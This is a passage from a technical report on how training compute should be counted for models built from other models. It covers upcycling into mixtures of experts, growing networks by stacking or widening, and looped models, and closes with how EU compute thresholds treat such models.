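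The shared ancestor also matters with Branch-Train-MiX. Nakamura and colleagues' version used 1,000 units of compute for pretraining, 300 for the three branches together and 500 × 1.75 = 875 for the MoE, where one unit is the compute the dense model needs for a billion tokens. The total is 2,175 units if the shared pretraining is counted once, but 5,175 by the plain sum, which counts it four times.

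### The first results: T5 and vision models

Komatsuzaki and colleagues upcycled several vision models and several sizes of T5, a Google language model that learns by filling in gaps in text. They compared the upcycled models with parents that continued training, and in some cases with MoEs trained from scratch. The table shows their results for the smallest T5, whose parent took 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP to train. The C4 figures give each model's accuracy at predicting missing tokens in C4, a collection of web text. SuperGLUE is a set of language-understanding tests, which the models took after fine-tuning.

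| Model | New compute, as a share of the parent's | C4 accuracy | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0 | 67.97 | 77.17 |
| Parent, trained further | 60% | 68.33 | 77.05 |
| Upcycled MoE | 60% | 69.78 | 79.23 |
| MoE from scratch | 60% | 69.52 | 74.45 |
| Upcycled MoE | 89% | 70.22 | 79.72 |
| MoE from scratch | 89% | 70.12 | 76.82 |
| Parent, trained further | 100% | 68.53 | 77.36 |
| Upcycled MoE | 149% | 70.83 | 79.86 |

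Upcycling was a better use of new compute than continuing to train the dense model. The upcycled model gained 1.8 points on C4 with 60% extra compute, while the dense model gained less than 0.6 with 100% extra. Upcycling also helped vision models. Raising one mid-sized model's accuracy on an image test by a point took 13% extra training time with upcycling and 58% without it.

The upcycled model's advantage over an MoE trained from scratch was smaller. On C4, it fell from 0.26 points at 60% of the parent's budget to 0.10 at 89%. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that the from-scratch model caught up after about 120%.

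Some later papers use the 120% figure in a way that implies a much bigger saving. Muennighoff and colleagues give the example of a parent trained on 2 trillion tokens, then upcycled and trained for another 400 billion. They say this matches an MoE trained from scratch on 2.4 trillion tokens, which would save 2 trillion and mean a re-use efficiency of about 1. Liew and colleagues repeat the example. But Komatsuzaki and colleagues compared models at equal new compute, so 120% is the point where the saving ended. The table confirms this for C4. The upcycled model's score after new training equal to 60% of the parent's budget was passed by an MoE trained from scratch before that MoE had used 89% of the parent's budget, whereas the later papers' reading would require 160%.

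One can estimate re-use efficiency from the same numbers. Based on interpolation between the two from-scratch results on C4, a model trained from scratch would need about 72% of the parent's budget to match the upcycled model's 69.78. Upcycling used 60%, so it saved 12% of the parent's budget, a re-use efficiency of 0.12. The re-use efficiency on SuperGLUE is much higher, at least 0.3, because the from-scratch model scored lower even with 89% of the parent's budget than the upcycled model did with 60%.

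Another of their experiments, on a large vision model, gives a similar range. The parent trained for seven passes through the data, and the upcycled model trained for seven more. In the version where each MoE pass used about as much compute as a dense one, the upcycled model scored 51.9% on the pretraining task. Models trained from scratch scored 50.4% after seven passes and 54.8% after 14, so the upcycled model's score corresponds to about nine passes from scratch. Seven of those nine match the upcycled model's own training, so the seven inherited passes were worth about two, or roughly 0.3 of their compute. On a separate image test, the fraction is closer to 0.5.

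### OLMoE: an earlier crossing

Muennighoff and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), repeated the comparison using a parent model that had trained for much longer. They converted their dense model OLMo-1B, already trained on 2 trillion tokens, into an MoE with eight experts, two of them active, and trained it on another 610 billion tokens. An otherwise identical MoE trained from scratch matched it after about 500 billion tokens and began to outperform it near 600 billion.

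The reported figure is 25% of the parent's budget, compared with 120% in the earlier study, but the 25% is a ratio of tokens. With two full-size experts active, each new token takes about 1.75 times as much compute as one of the parent's, so the crossing comes at about 44% in FLOP, which is still far earlier than 120%.

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the models are designed differently. The T5 models have a separate encoder and decoder, and in the encoder each expert chooses which tokens to process, whereas OLMoE has only a decoder and each token chooses its experts. The other is that OLMo-1B had trained on far more data than is efficient for its size. Its weights were probably already close to the best available for a dense model, which may leave little room for the copies to change in later training.

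In the earlier study, Komatsuzaki and colleagues upcycled a vision model at several points in its training and found a fairly steady benefit. They measured that benefit against continued dense training, so it doesn't show how long the lead over a from-scratch MoE would last, and it doesn't contradict the second explanation.

Muennighoff and colleagues also object that upcycling ties the new model to its parent's design. OLMo-1B lacked a normalisation step in its attention blocks, and its initial weights were drawn from a distribution that they later found less stable. These flaws can't explain the crossing, because the from-scratch model in the comparison shared them. But being tied to the parent's design gave the team another reason to train the final OLMoE from scratch, on 5 trillion tokens.

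### A scaling law for upcycling

Liew and colleagues, at SB Intuitions in Tokyo, set out to explain why the two studies disagreed. They trained dense models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, saved them at different stages, upcycled each one and trained it for various lengths of time. For MoEs with eight experts and two active, they fitted this law:

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln D₁) + B × N₁^(−β) + E

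L is the loss and N₁ is the number of parameters in the dense parent, excluding those that convert tokens to and from numbers. The last two terms don't depend on the amount of data. The fitted values are A = 16.3, α₁ = 0.043, α₂ = 0.085, α₃ = 0.000798, B = 8.53, β = 0.112 and E = 0.165.

The parent's token count, D₁, appears twice in the first term. A larger D₁ makes D₁^(−α₁) smaller, which lowers the loss at the start. But it also brings the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so the loss falls more slowly as training continues. Liew and colleagues suggest, much as "OLMoE" does, that copies of a well-trained block are already near a good solution and are harder to specialise. They do not derive the interaction term from theory, but including it cut the error in predicting held-out results from 0.0095 to 0.0031 on a model with 100 million parameters. The strength of the effect is uncertain, since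 α₃ was ten times as large in the fit for that model as in the joint fit.

For MoEs trained from scratch, the fitted law is

L = 32.0 × D^(−0.161) + 7.05 × N₁^(−0.080) + 0.165.

The following table applies both laws to a hypothetical dense model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens. The fourth column shows how many tokens an MoE trained from scratch would need to match the upcycled one.

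| New tokens | Upcycled loss | From-scratch loss | From-scratch tokens to match | Re-use efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 2.430 | 2.526 | 3.7 billion | 0.15 |
| 5 billion | 2.347 | 2.387 | 6.7 billion | 0.15 |
| 8 billion | 2.305 | 2.323 | 9.1 billion | 0.10 |
| 12 billion | 2.271 | 2.271 | 12 billion | 0 |
| 20 billion | 2.229 | 2.211 | 17 billion | −0.25 |

In the first row, for example, starting from the parent saves 1.7 billion tokens of MoE training. Each of these tokens takes 1.75 times the parent's compute per token, so the saving equals the compute for about 3 billion of the parent's 20 billion tokens, or 0.15 of the parent's training compute. The saving falls to zero after 12 billion new tokens, and beyond that the upcycled model is worse than one trained from scratch.

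The exact crossing point is uncertain because the upcycling law has an error of about 0.015 in the loss, nearly the whole gap between the curves at 8 billion tokens. The table also doesn't show that upcycling makes the model worse at first. By the fitted law for dense models, the parent has a loss of 2.372. A from-scratch MoE would need 5.6 billion tokens to reach that loss, using almost half as much compute as the parent did. But after 2 billion new tokens, the upcycled model is still worse than its parent. Liew and colleagues also saw the loss rise at first in their experiments, when they raised the learning rate again for the new stage.

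The paper's largest upcycled MoE came from a parent with about 1.1 billion parameters, trained on 74 billion tokens, and was then trained on 37 billion more. It averaged 52.9 over seven benchmarks, against the parent's 50.0, so the conversion and new training helped. But the two fitted curves cross at about 37 billion tokens, so an MoE trained from scratch on only those 37 billion tokens should have reached roughly the same loss. Training the parent took about 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP, and the new training took about 4.2 × 10^20.

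The crossing comes at about 105% of the parent's compute for a parent trained on 20 billion tokens and 90% for one trained on 74 billion. OLMoE's 44%, for a parent trained on 2 trillion, continues the trend. In absolute terms, the crossing comes later for a longer-trained parent, but less than proportionally. Liew and colleagues fitted their law to runs of at most a few hundred billion tokens, and it shouldn't be used at OLMoE's scale. With 2 trillion parent tokens, the law's curves never cross, whereas the real ones did.

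They also give a simpler rule for a developer who plans to train the MoE on as many tokens as the parent was trained on. For a parent with 1 billion parameters, upcycling is worthwhile only if that number of tokens is below about 4 billion, and the limit falls as the parent gets larger. If no parent exists yet, they find it better to train either a dense model or an MoE directly than to split the compute between training a parent and upcycling it.

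### Newer results

Developers still upcycle when they have a good dense model and limited compute. *Marco-MoE* reports that upcycling significantly speeds up pretraining. Ai2 has trained its own dense models but again decided against upcycling in October 2026. Tao and colleagues start from random weights because they expect to train for much longer than the 500 billion tokens over which the upcycled OLMoE kept its lead. They say upcycling may still suit a short continuation from a compatible parent model.

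DivMoE, also from October 2026, is a new way of building an MoE from small experts. Lou and colleagues trained four copies of a dense model on different subjects, for 10 billion tokens each, cut each copy's feed-forward blocks in half, and used the halves as experts. For each token, the router may pick at most one expert per subject. They compared this with six other methods, training every MoE on the same 500 billion tokens after it was built. These are the average scores on 11 benchmarks:

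| Method | From Qwen3-1.7B | From Llama 3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| MoE from scratch | 20.7 | 18.5 |
| Plain copying | 45.1 | 32.8 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 50.8 | 35.5 |
| Nvidia's method | 50.5 | 35.1 |
| Drop-Upcycling, full-size experts | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Drop-Upcycling, small experts | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| DivMoE | 54.3 | 37.4 |

Taken at face value, the first row would make the parents enormously valuable. But it looks like a failed run. The from-scratch model in the Qwen3 column answered only 30.5% of BoolQ's yes-or-no questions correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A comparison with it can't show how much compute the parent saved. (There are other reasons for caution. The paper gives DivMoE's score on the HumanEval programming test as 49.0 in one table and 25.6 in another, apparently for the same model.)

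The comparisons between upcycling methods are more informative. Nvidia's method beat plain copying by 5.4 points with the Qwen3 parent and 2.3 with the Llama one. Drop-Upcycling worked with full-size experts but collapsed with small ones, so a result for one way of building experts may not apply to another. Lou and colleagues also continued training the dense Qwen3 parent on as much data as DivMoE received in total, and DivMoE finished only about 2 points ahead.

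### What the crossing means for counting compute

When an upcycled model and a from-scratch MoE reach the same quality with the same new compute, re-use efficiency is zero by definition. The from-scratch equivalent then equals the new compute and includes none of the parent's, while cumulative compute includes all of it. In OLMoE's comparison, the two models matched when the new training had used 44% as much compute as the parent's training, so cumulative compute was 1.44 ÷ 0.44, or about 3.3 times the from-scratch equivalent.

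Even at the moment of conversion, the parent saves less compute than was used to train it, because MoEs learn more from each FLOP than dense models do. In a separate comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues, an MoE matched a dense model with equal active parameters after about a third of the training compute. At that rate, a parent converted without any loss in quality has a re-use efficiency of only about 0.33. The fitted laws gave almost 0.5 for the parent trained on 20 billion tokens. After conversion, re-use efficiency depends on how long training continues.

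The 7-billion-parameter dense model from the start of the report took 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and its upcycled version has 12 billion active parameters. The table shows what happens as that MoE trains for longer, assuming that an MoE trained from scratch catches up with it at 44% of the parent's compute, as in OLMoE's experiment.

| New tokens | New compute, in FLOP | Cumulative compute, in FLOP | Inherited share |
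|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 100% |
| 225 billion | 1.6 × 10^22 | 1.00 × 10^23 | 84% |
| 510 billion (crossing) | 3.7 × 10^22 | 1.21 × 10^23 | 70% |
| 1.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.85 × 10^23 | 45% |
| 5 trillion | 3.6 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 19% |

The model's cumulative compute passes the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP after about 225 billion new tokens, while its new compute alone doesn't pass it until about 1.4 trillion. Its from-scratch equivalent stays below the threshold between those points. The equivalent would be 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP at 225 billion tokens even with a re-use efficiency of 0.5, and after the crossing it is no higher than the new compute.

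Counting only new compute gives too low a figure at first. Immediately after the conversion, the figure is zero, even though the model is about as capable as its parent. It becomes accurate at the crossing and slightly too high afterwards. Cumulative compute is too high throughout, but the excess matters less in a long run, where the parent's compute is a small part of the total.

With a better conversion method, a model trained from scratch might catch up later or not at all. Drop-Upcycling was still ahead after 500 billion tokens. At 1.75 times the parent's compute per token, that training took roughly 88% as much compute as the parent's, twice the share at which OLMoE's upcycled model lost its lead. So a regulator could not set the credit from the parent's size and the number of new tokens alone. It would also need to know how the developer made the experts, and have a sound from-scratch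 run for comparison. A developer who upcycles to save compute has little reason to pay for that run.

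## How is a larger network started from a smaller one, and how much compute does that save?

A grown model starts from a smaller parent. Training the parent can take a small fraction of the compute that the larger model needs, so growth is more likely than upcycling to save compute overall. Published savings range from about 20% to more than 50%, but only some of these figures include the compute used to train the parent.

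### Enlarging a network without changing its output

In *Net2Net*, Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) described two ways to enlarge a network so that it still computes the same function. They worked on image classifiers and wanted to avoid starting from random weights every time a researcher tried a bigger design.

One way to widen a layer is to copy some of its hidden units along with their incoming weights, then divide the outgoing weights of each copied unit by the number of copies, counting the original. For example, in a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, each row of a matrix W holds one hidden unit's incoming weights, and a vector v holds the outgoing weights.

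```
Before                 After copying unit 2

W = |  1   2 |         W = |  1   2 |
    |  3  -1 |             |  3  -1 |
                           |  3  -1 |

v = [ 2   4 ]          v = [ 2   2   2 ]
```

For the input (1, 1), the original hidden units have values 3 and 2, so the output is 2 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 14. The widened network's hidden units have values 3, 2 and 2, so its output is 2 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 14. The outputs match for every other input because the two copies, each with half the original outgoing weight, together contribute the same amount as the original unit.

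As in upcycling, identical copies could stay identical during training. Chen and colleagues therefore add a little noise to the copies, unless training already includes enough randomness, for example from dropout, which switches units off at random.

One way to deepen a network is to insert a layer whose weight matrix is the identity, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This layer passes the values 3, 2 and 2 through unchanged. The activation function that usually follows turns negative values into zero, so it has no effect on values that have already been through it. Some other activation functions would change the values again, so the method doesn't work with them. Transformers offer another way, because each block adds its output to its input. If the last weights in a new block are zero, the block adds nothing until training changes them.

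In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a narrow classifier with about 30% of the usual parameters in most layers, then widened it to full size. The widened network reached the same final accuracy as a full-size network trained from random weights, and reached it sooner.

### Stacking layers

The simplest way to grow a transformer is to repeat its layers. If the parent has layers A, B and C, stacking gives ABCABC, while interleaving gives AABBCC. Both change the function the network computes. In the stacked model, for example, the second A receives the output of C, which it was not trained on.

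In *Stacking Your Transformers*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2024) compared stacking with interleaving by tripling an 8-layer language model. The interleaved model did as well as the stacked one at first and then fell behind. They link this to how many neighbouring layers were already neighbours in the parent. When a three-layer model ABC is doubled, that is true of four pairs out of five in the stacked order, ABCABC, and two out of five in the interleaved order, AABBCC. The choice of layers also matters. When they grew a 6-layer model to 24 layers, repeating the whole model four times was among the best options, while repeating only the first three layers was worse than training from scratch.

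Depth up-scaling applies the same idea to a finished model. SOLAR 10.7B started with two copies of the 32-layer Mistral 7B, removed the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and joined them. The result has 48 layers, made up of Mistral's layers 1 to 24 followed by layers 9 to 32, and the only new junction is where layer 24 feeds layer 9. Unlike the "frankenmerges" that hobbyists make, it then went through further pretraining. Mistral 7B's weights were openly available, so the SOLAR project didn't have to pay for Mistral's training.

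### Learning how to grow

Wang, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training*, let gradient descent decide how to build the larger model. Their method, LiGO, makes every weight in the new model a weighted sum of the parent's weights:

Θ_large = M × Θ_small,

where Θ is the full list of a model's weights and M is a matrix to be learned. M would be far too big to learn directly. One of their tests grows BERT-Small, a text model with 6 layers and a width of 512, into BERT-Base, with 12 layers and a width of 768. Even if each layer had just one square weight matrix, M would contain about 11 trillion numbers.

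LiGO therefore builds M out of smaller pieces. It first widens each parent layer's matrix W_j by multiplying it on both sides, which makes the new rows and columns mixtures of the old ones. It then makes each new layer a blend of all the widened layers:

new layer l = Σ_j w_lj × (B_j × W_j × A_jᵀ).

In the BERT example, each A and B has 768 × 512 entries, and there are 12 × 6 = 72 blending weights w for each kind of matrix. LiGO adjusts A, B and w for 100 training steps, using the large model's ordinary loss. The developer then discards M and trains the large model as usual. Stacking, interleaving and Net2Net's widening are special cases of LiGO with particular values of M.

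Compared with training from scratch, LiGO saved 44.7% of the compute on BERT-Base, while stacking saved 34.1%. LiGO also saved 22.5% on GPT2-Medium, a text generator, and 55.4% on DeiT-B, an image classifier. Mango, a later method of the same kind, reportedly saved 76.4% on a vision model and 39.2% on BERT-Base. Mango's BERT-Base figure is lower than LiGO's, but percentages from different papers may be measured against different baselines.

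### Growing a mixture of experts

An MoE can grow in depth or in its number of experts, with different effects on compute. The upcycled MoE in the earlier example had eight experts per layer, 42 billion parameters in total and 12 billion active. Repeating every layer once would bring it to about 84 billion in total and 24 billion active, doubling the compute per token. Copying every expert once, with the router still choosing two, would bring the total to 82 billion but leave 12 billion active, so the compute per token would stay the same.

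Copying experts can change the model's output. If the router's weights are copied too, the two copies of an expert always get equal scores. A router that selects two experts would then select both copies of the highest-scoring expert and drop the one that previously ranked second. Orthogonal growth, a method from 2025, adds depth by copying layers and width by copying experts with some added noise. Meituan initialised LongCat-Flash, a 560-billion-parameter MoE from 2025, by growing a smaller model.

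### Who pays for the parent?

Suppose a developer uses 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP to train a dense model with 3.5 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. The developer then doubles the model's size and trains it on another trillion tokens, using 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Suppose also that a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch needs 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP to perform equally well.

If the parent model already existed, growing it took 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, 29% less than the 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP needed to train from scratch. If the developer had to train the parent first, the total is 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, 7% more than from scratch. Re-use efficiency, the compute saved divided by the parent's training compute, is (5.9 − 4.2) ÷ 2.1, or about 0.8, in both cases.

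More generally, let s be the saving excluding the parent's training compute, and p that compute, both as shares of the from-scratch run. The saving including the parent is s − p, and re-use efficiency is s/p, so growth saves compute overall only when re-use efficiency is above 1. A developer who downloads the parent, or who needed a small model anyway, can reasonably use s. Someone who plans to train the parent only to get the large model should use s − p.

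Wang and colleagues include LiGO's own 100 steps in their figures but apparently not the parent's training, since they describe the method as reusing models that are already available. The parent, BERT-Small, has about 22% as many weights in its layers as BERT-Base and trained for 220,000 steps. If each step covered the same number of tokens, its training took as much compute as about 49,000 steps of BERT-Base, or about 12% of the from-scratch run's 400,000 steps. Including that compute reduces the saving from 44.7% to about 32%.

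When the parent was a BERT-Small trained for only 50,000 steps, the saving fell to 35.2%. Training this parent took only about 3% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch, so the saving with the parent included is again about 32%. Training the parent for another 170,000 steps saved roughly as much compute as it used.

The table compares reported savings with estimates that include the parent's training compute. For DeiT-B and GPT2-Medium, the estimates assume that the parent was trained on as much data as the from-scratch model.

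| Growth | Reported saving | Parent's training included? | Saving with the parent included |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiGO, BERT-Base | 44.7% | Apparently not | About 32% |
| LiGO, DeiT-B | 55.4% | Apparently not | About 30% |
| LiGO, GPT2-Medium | 22.5% | Apparently not | About −6% |
| Staged training, language models | Up to 22% | Probably | Up to 22% |
| Stacking, 7-billion-parameter model | 35% | Yes | 35% |

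Like the invented case, GPT2-Medium has a re-use efficiency of about 0.8, and growth would use more compute than it saved if the parent had trained for that long.

The fourth row comes from *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models* by Shen, Walsh and colleagues (2022). They treat growth as a planned part of a single run, so the figure probably covers all stages. Their method enlarges the whole training state, including the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser's running averages. They argue that a good growth step should preserve both the loss and the speed at which it falls. A network that starts at the parent's loss but then learns slowly may save very little compute.

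### Stacking at billions of parameters

The last row of the table comes from the stacking experiments by Du and colleagues, which went up to 7 billion parameters. They trained a parent model with a quarter of the target's layers on 10 billion tokens, stacked four copies of it, and trained the result on over 300 billion tokens. The grown 7-billion-parameter model reached the same loss as a model trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens, but used the compute needed to train the full-size model on 194 billion. They call this a 54.6% speedup, because 300 ÷ 194 is 1.546. The compute saving is 35% after counting the parent's training.

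The parent was a quarter of the size, so training it on 10 billion tokens took as much compute as training the full-size model on 2.5 billion. The grown model then needed about 191.5 billion tokens to do what took the other model 300 billion, a saving of 108.5 billion. Dividing that saving by the parent's 2.5 billion gives a re-use efficiency of about 43.

For the efficiency to be that high, the parent must have provided a starting point from which later training was more productive, not just spared the large model work that the parent had already done. The experiments on the parent's training length support this. Stacking layers with random weights was about as good as ordinary training from scratch, but a parent trained on just 1 billion tokens gave a clear speedup. Cumulative compute overstates what a merged or upcycled model gained from its parents, but for the grown model it is too low,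 at 35% below the from-scratch equivalent.

Du and colleagues fitted a rule for how long to train the parent:

log₁₀ d = 0.88 × log₁₀ N + 163.27 / log₁₀ C − 5.74,

where d is the parent's number of training tokens, N is the size of the large model and C is the total compute budget. They suggest making the parent a quarter of the target's size. For a model like Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, this means a parent with 17.5 billion parameters trained on about 42 billion tokens. The parent would take 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.5% of the 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP needed for the main run. For a given model size, the rule recommends less training for the parent as the budget grows.

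Some of their other results are harder to reconcile with earlier work. They compared four ways of adding weights, in depth and in width, by growing a model from 400 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Stacking gave a speedup of 49%, but none of the width methods beat training from scratch. Preserving the parent's function also mattered less than Net2Net's reasoning would suggest. Stacking did best even though the loss jumps right after it, and adding 20% noise to a model widened to preserve the parent's function improved the model. LiGO did save compute by widening BERT models, but apparently without counting the compute used to train the parent.

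How long the advantage lasts is less certain. Du and colleagues trained a grown 410-million-parameter model on 750 billion tokens, nearly 100 times the amount usually considered efficient for its size. The speedup was 53% at 400 billion tokens and 31% at 700 billion, so the compute saving fell from 35% to 24%. They fitted a curve to the gap in loss and predicted that the grown model would still be ahead after 8 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as they tested. Their runs also stopped partway through the planned decline in the learning rate, so the comparison doesn't cover finished models.

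### Why heavily trained parents add less

Developers who start from a downloaded model usually inherit far more training than the stacking rule recommends. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, studied what happens as the parent's training gets longer. They used parents with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained each on different numbers of tokens, and then either grew them or continued training them on new kinds of data. Their law for models doubled by stacking has the same form as the one for upcycling:

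L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln D₁) + B × N^(−β) + E

D₁ and D₂ are again the numbers of tokens used before and after the change, and N is the size of the parent. The fitted exponents are α₁ = 0.087, α₂ = 0.119, α₃ = 0.003 and β = 0.173.

As with upcycling, training the parent for longer lowers the starting loss but makes the loss fall more slowly afterwards. With a parent trained on 10 billion tokens, the exponent on D₂ is about −0.050, so ten times as many new tokens reduce the first term by 11%. With a parent trained on 1 trillion tokens, the exponent is about −0.036 and the reduction is 8%. For models trained from scratch, it is 19%. These figures are approximate because the paper gives α₃ to only one significant digit. Leaving out the α₃ term more than doubled the prediction error for stacked models. The same law fits models that keep their size and continue training on code, though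 the effect is weaker.

The results for a model grown from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters show the slowdown directly:

| New tokens | Loss, parent trained on 9 billion tokens | Loss, parent trained on 74 billion tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 billion | 2.1997 | 2.1913 | 0.0083 |
| 185 billion | 2.1823 | 2.1764 | 0.0060 |
| 221 billion | 2.1780 | 2.1728 | 0.0052 |
| 258 billion | 2.1659 | 2.1616 | 0.0043 |

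The longer-trained parent still led to a lower loss after growth, but its advantage had halved to 0.004 by the last row. Its extra 65 billion tokens took as much compute as training the grown model on 32 billion tokens. In the first column of losses, each additional 37 billion tokens after growth lowered the loss by 0.004 to 0.017. So if both stages share one compute budget, the extra compute was probably better used to train the grown model.

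Liew and Kato don't know exactly why this happens. They found that longer-trained parents produce larger gradients in the second stage. This suggests that the weights have settled in a place where the loss changes steeply, which makes further learning difficult. The size of the weights and the noisiness of the loss curves showed no clear pattern. They also offer a toy model in which knowledge is a tree with k branches at every fork, and a model learns at a rate set by the exponent λ / ln k. If first-stage training multiplies k by D₁^δ, the exponent becomes

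λ / (ln k + δ ln D₁) ≈ α − θ ln D₁,

where α is the original exponent and θ is a constant. This reproduces the logarithm in the fitted law, but only because of the assumption about how k grows, for which they have no direct evidence.

A model trained from scratch should eventually overtake the grown one. Liew and Kato calculate when this happens if the parent, the grown model and the from-scratch model all train on the same number of tokens. For a 100-billion-parameter parent stacked to 200 billion, it happens at about 13 trillion tokens, where re-use efficiency is zero. Larger models reach this point earlier. The estimate is rough because it extends the law from parents of at most 1 billion parameters to one a hundred times larger. The law also predicts that grown models with less-trained parents will eventually overtake those with longer-trained ones. Liew and Kato looked for this by training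 a very small model on up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, but random variation between runs was too large to tell whether it happened.

This law is compatible with the large savings that Du and colleagues found, because their parent models had trained on only 10 billion tokens. A finished open model contributes far more compute than a lightly trained parent, but each unit of it helps the grown model much less. A regulator who applied a single re-use efficiency to all grown models would therefore give too little credit for lightly trained parents or too much for finished ones.

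### Looped models

A developer can also make a network deeper without adding parameters. A looped model passes each token through the same block of layers several times, reusing its weights. This takes up no more storage, but each extra pass adds compute, both in training and when the model is used.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UpLoop*, combined looping with growth to make a strict comparison. Their models match ordinary dense models in parameters, training tokens and total training FLOP, with every stage included. Training has four stages:

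1. Train a model with a quarter of the final number of layers on the first 9.7% of the tokens.
2. Stack it to half the final depth and train until 23.0% of the tokens are used.
3. Keep the outer layers, make three copies of the middle half to reach full depth, and train until 44.3%.
4. Loop a block in the middle for the rest of training.

The early stages use less compute per token because the model is shallow. This saves about 14% of the total compute budget by the end of the third stage. The saving covers the extra compute used by the loop, which makes the model run as if it had a quarter more layers.

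At 1.3 billion parameters, the loss fell from 2.43 for the dense model to 2.40. The average score on 22 tasks rose from 22.99 to 27.52, but more than half of that gain came from two tests of how well a model tracks the values of variables. Accuracy on one of these rose from 58% to 91%. Scores on some tests of factual knowledge fell slightly. The from-scratch equivalent would therefore be much higher when measured by some tests than by others, as it was for Minerva.

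Loss gives a steadier comparison. At 370 million parameters, UpLoop matched the loss of a dense model with as many separate layers as UpLoop has layer passes. The dense model was trained from scratch on the same number of tokens and used 1.20 times as much compute, so UpLoop saved about 17%. A model that looped from the start of training also used 1.20 times as much compute but had a slightly higher loss. Liang and colleagues cite another recent experiment in which grown models reached full depth with about 77% of the usual training compute. These savings are smaller than most of the earlier headline figures, and they come from schedules in which the developer runs every stage of training.

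Loops can also be added to a finished model. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, took eight of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B and trained the model to loop the middle four an average of 32 times. To save compute, they ran the backward pass through only the last eight loops. The usual formula of 6ND then no longer works, and they replace it with

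C = (6N₁ + 2N₂) × D.

N₁ is the number of weights used in forward passes that have a backward pass, and N₂ is the number used in forward passes that don't. Both include a weight once for each time the model uses it. Measured in layers, N₁ is 2 + 8 × 4 + 2 = 36 and N₂ is 24 × 4 = 96, so each token takes 6 × 36 + 2 × 96 = 408 units of compute. An auditor who knew only the parameter count and the number of tokens would put the model's eight stored layers into 6ND and get 48 units per token, less than an eighth of the real figure.

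McLeish and colleagues also trained the same looped design from random weights. After 120 billion tokens, the model that started from Llama was still clearly ahead, and extending the loss curves suggests that the randomly initialized model would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up. Training on that many tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, while the last stage of the Llama parent's training, on 9 trillion tokens, took roughly 5.4 × 10^22. Meta made the parent by pruning an 8-billion-parameter model, then trained it on the outputs of that model and a 70-billion-parameter one, so full cumulative compute would also include the training of both larger models.

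Adding a loop after training, so that some of the model's layers run twice, doesn't always make the model better. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, tested this on Alibaba's Qwen models by comparing each looped model with a twin that had the same further training without the loop. Repeating m of a model's N layers multiplies the compute per token by (N + m)/N, which was 1.25 to 1.29 in their tests. If the looped model beat its twin, they checked whether it also beat the best result the twin could get with the same amount of compute for answering, for example by writing longer answers.

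Only the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, passed both tests. It averaged 48.3% on two sets of mathematics problems, against 44.2% for its twin. At 4 and 9 billion parameters, loops brought no significant gain, and one training method made the 4-billion-parameter model clearly worse. The benchmarks were hard enough to show an improvement, since the ordinary 9-billion-parameter model scored up to 13 points higher than the 4-billion one.

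The baseline made a large difference here too. Many of the small model's wrong answers were unfinished because it kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Making the unlooped version stop shortly before the limit and give an answer raised its score from 44% to 54%, a larger gain than the loop produced. With this rule applied to both models, the loop's advantage at equal compute was 2.5 points. Sukthanker and Cameron conclude that adding a loop after pretraining is worth the extra compute only for small models that can't be given more parameters. A count of training compute would include little of that extra compute, because most of it is used when the model generates answers, which takes at least 25% more compute per token.

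## What do laws and proposed standards tell developers to count?

A law that relies on training compute has to settle how large the total is for a model built from other models, and who must comply if that total is high. A merged model's total may be large even though the developer who merged it trained almost nothing. The EU has rules on both points. California's law covers them in a few short definitions, and the proposals from industry and researchers mostly concern the total.

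The EU's rules are in the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, and there is no sign that the Commission has changed them since. In May 2026 its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still listed only the July 2025 text. A law firm's update, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but these dates are probably errors because the update's description matches the 2025 version. There is also no formal technical standard that gives more detail. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies for one on general-purpose models.

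### Two measures of training compute

"Training compute" has two meanings in the guidelines. To check whether a model passes 10^25 FLOP, its developer estimates cumulative compute, which generally includes everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. For a model without systemic risk, the developer counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model", and uses this narrower figure to check whether the model passes 10^23 FLOP.

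The two figures can differ widely. Suppose Base, the invented 70-billion-parameter model, generates a trillion tokens of text. Its developer selects the best tenth, keeps it private, and trains a 7-billion-parameter model on it. That training takes 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP. Generating the text takes 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the developer has to include the rejected nine tenths in the cumulative figure, because the Commission reasons that nobody could have selected the best samples without generating them all. Cumulative compute is therefore 34 times the narrower figure and exceeds 10^23 FLOP. But on the most natural reading, the 10^23 test doesn't count the compute for generating the text, so the small model stays well below the threshold.

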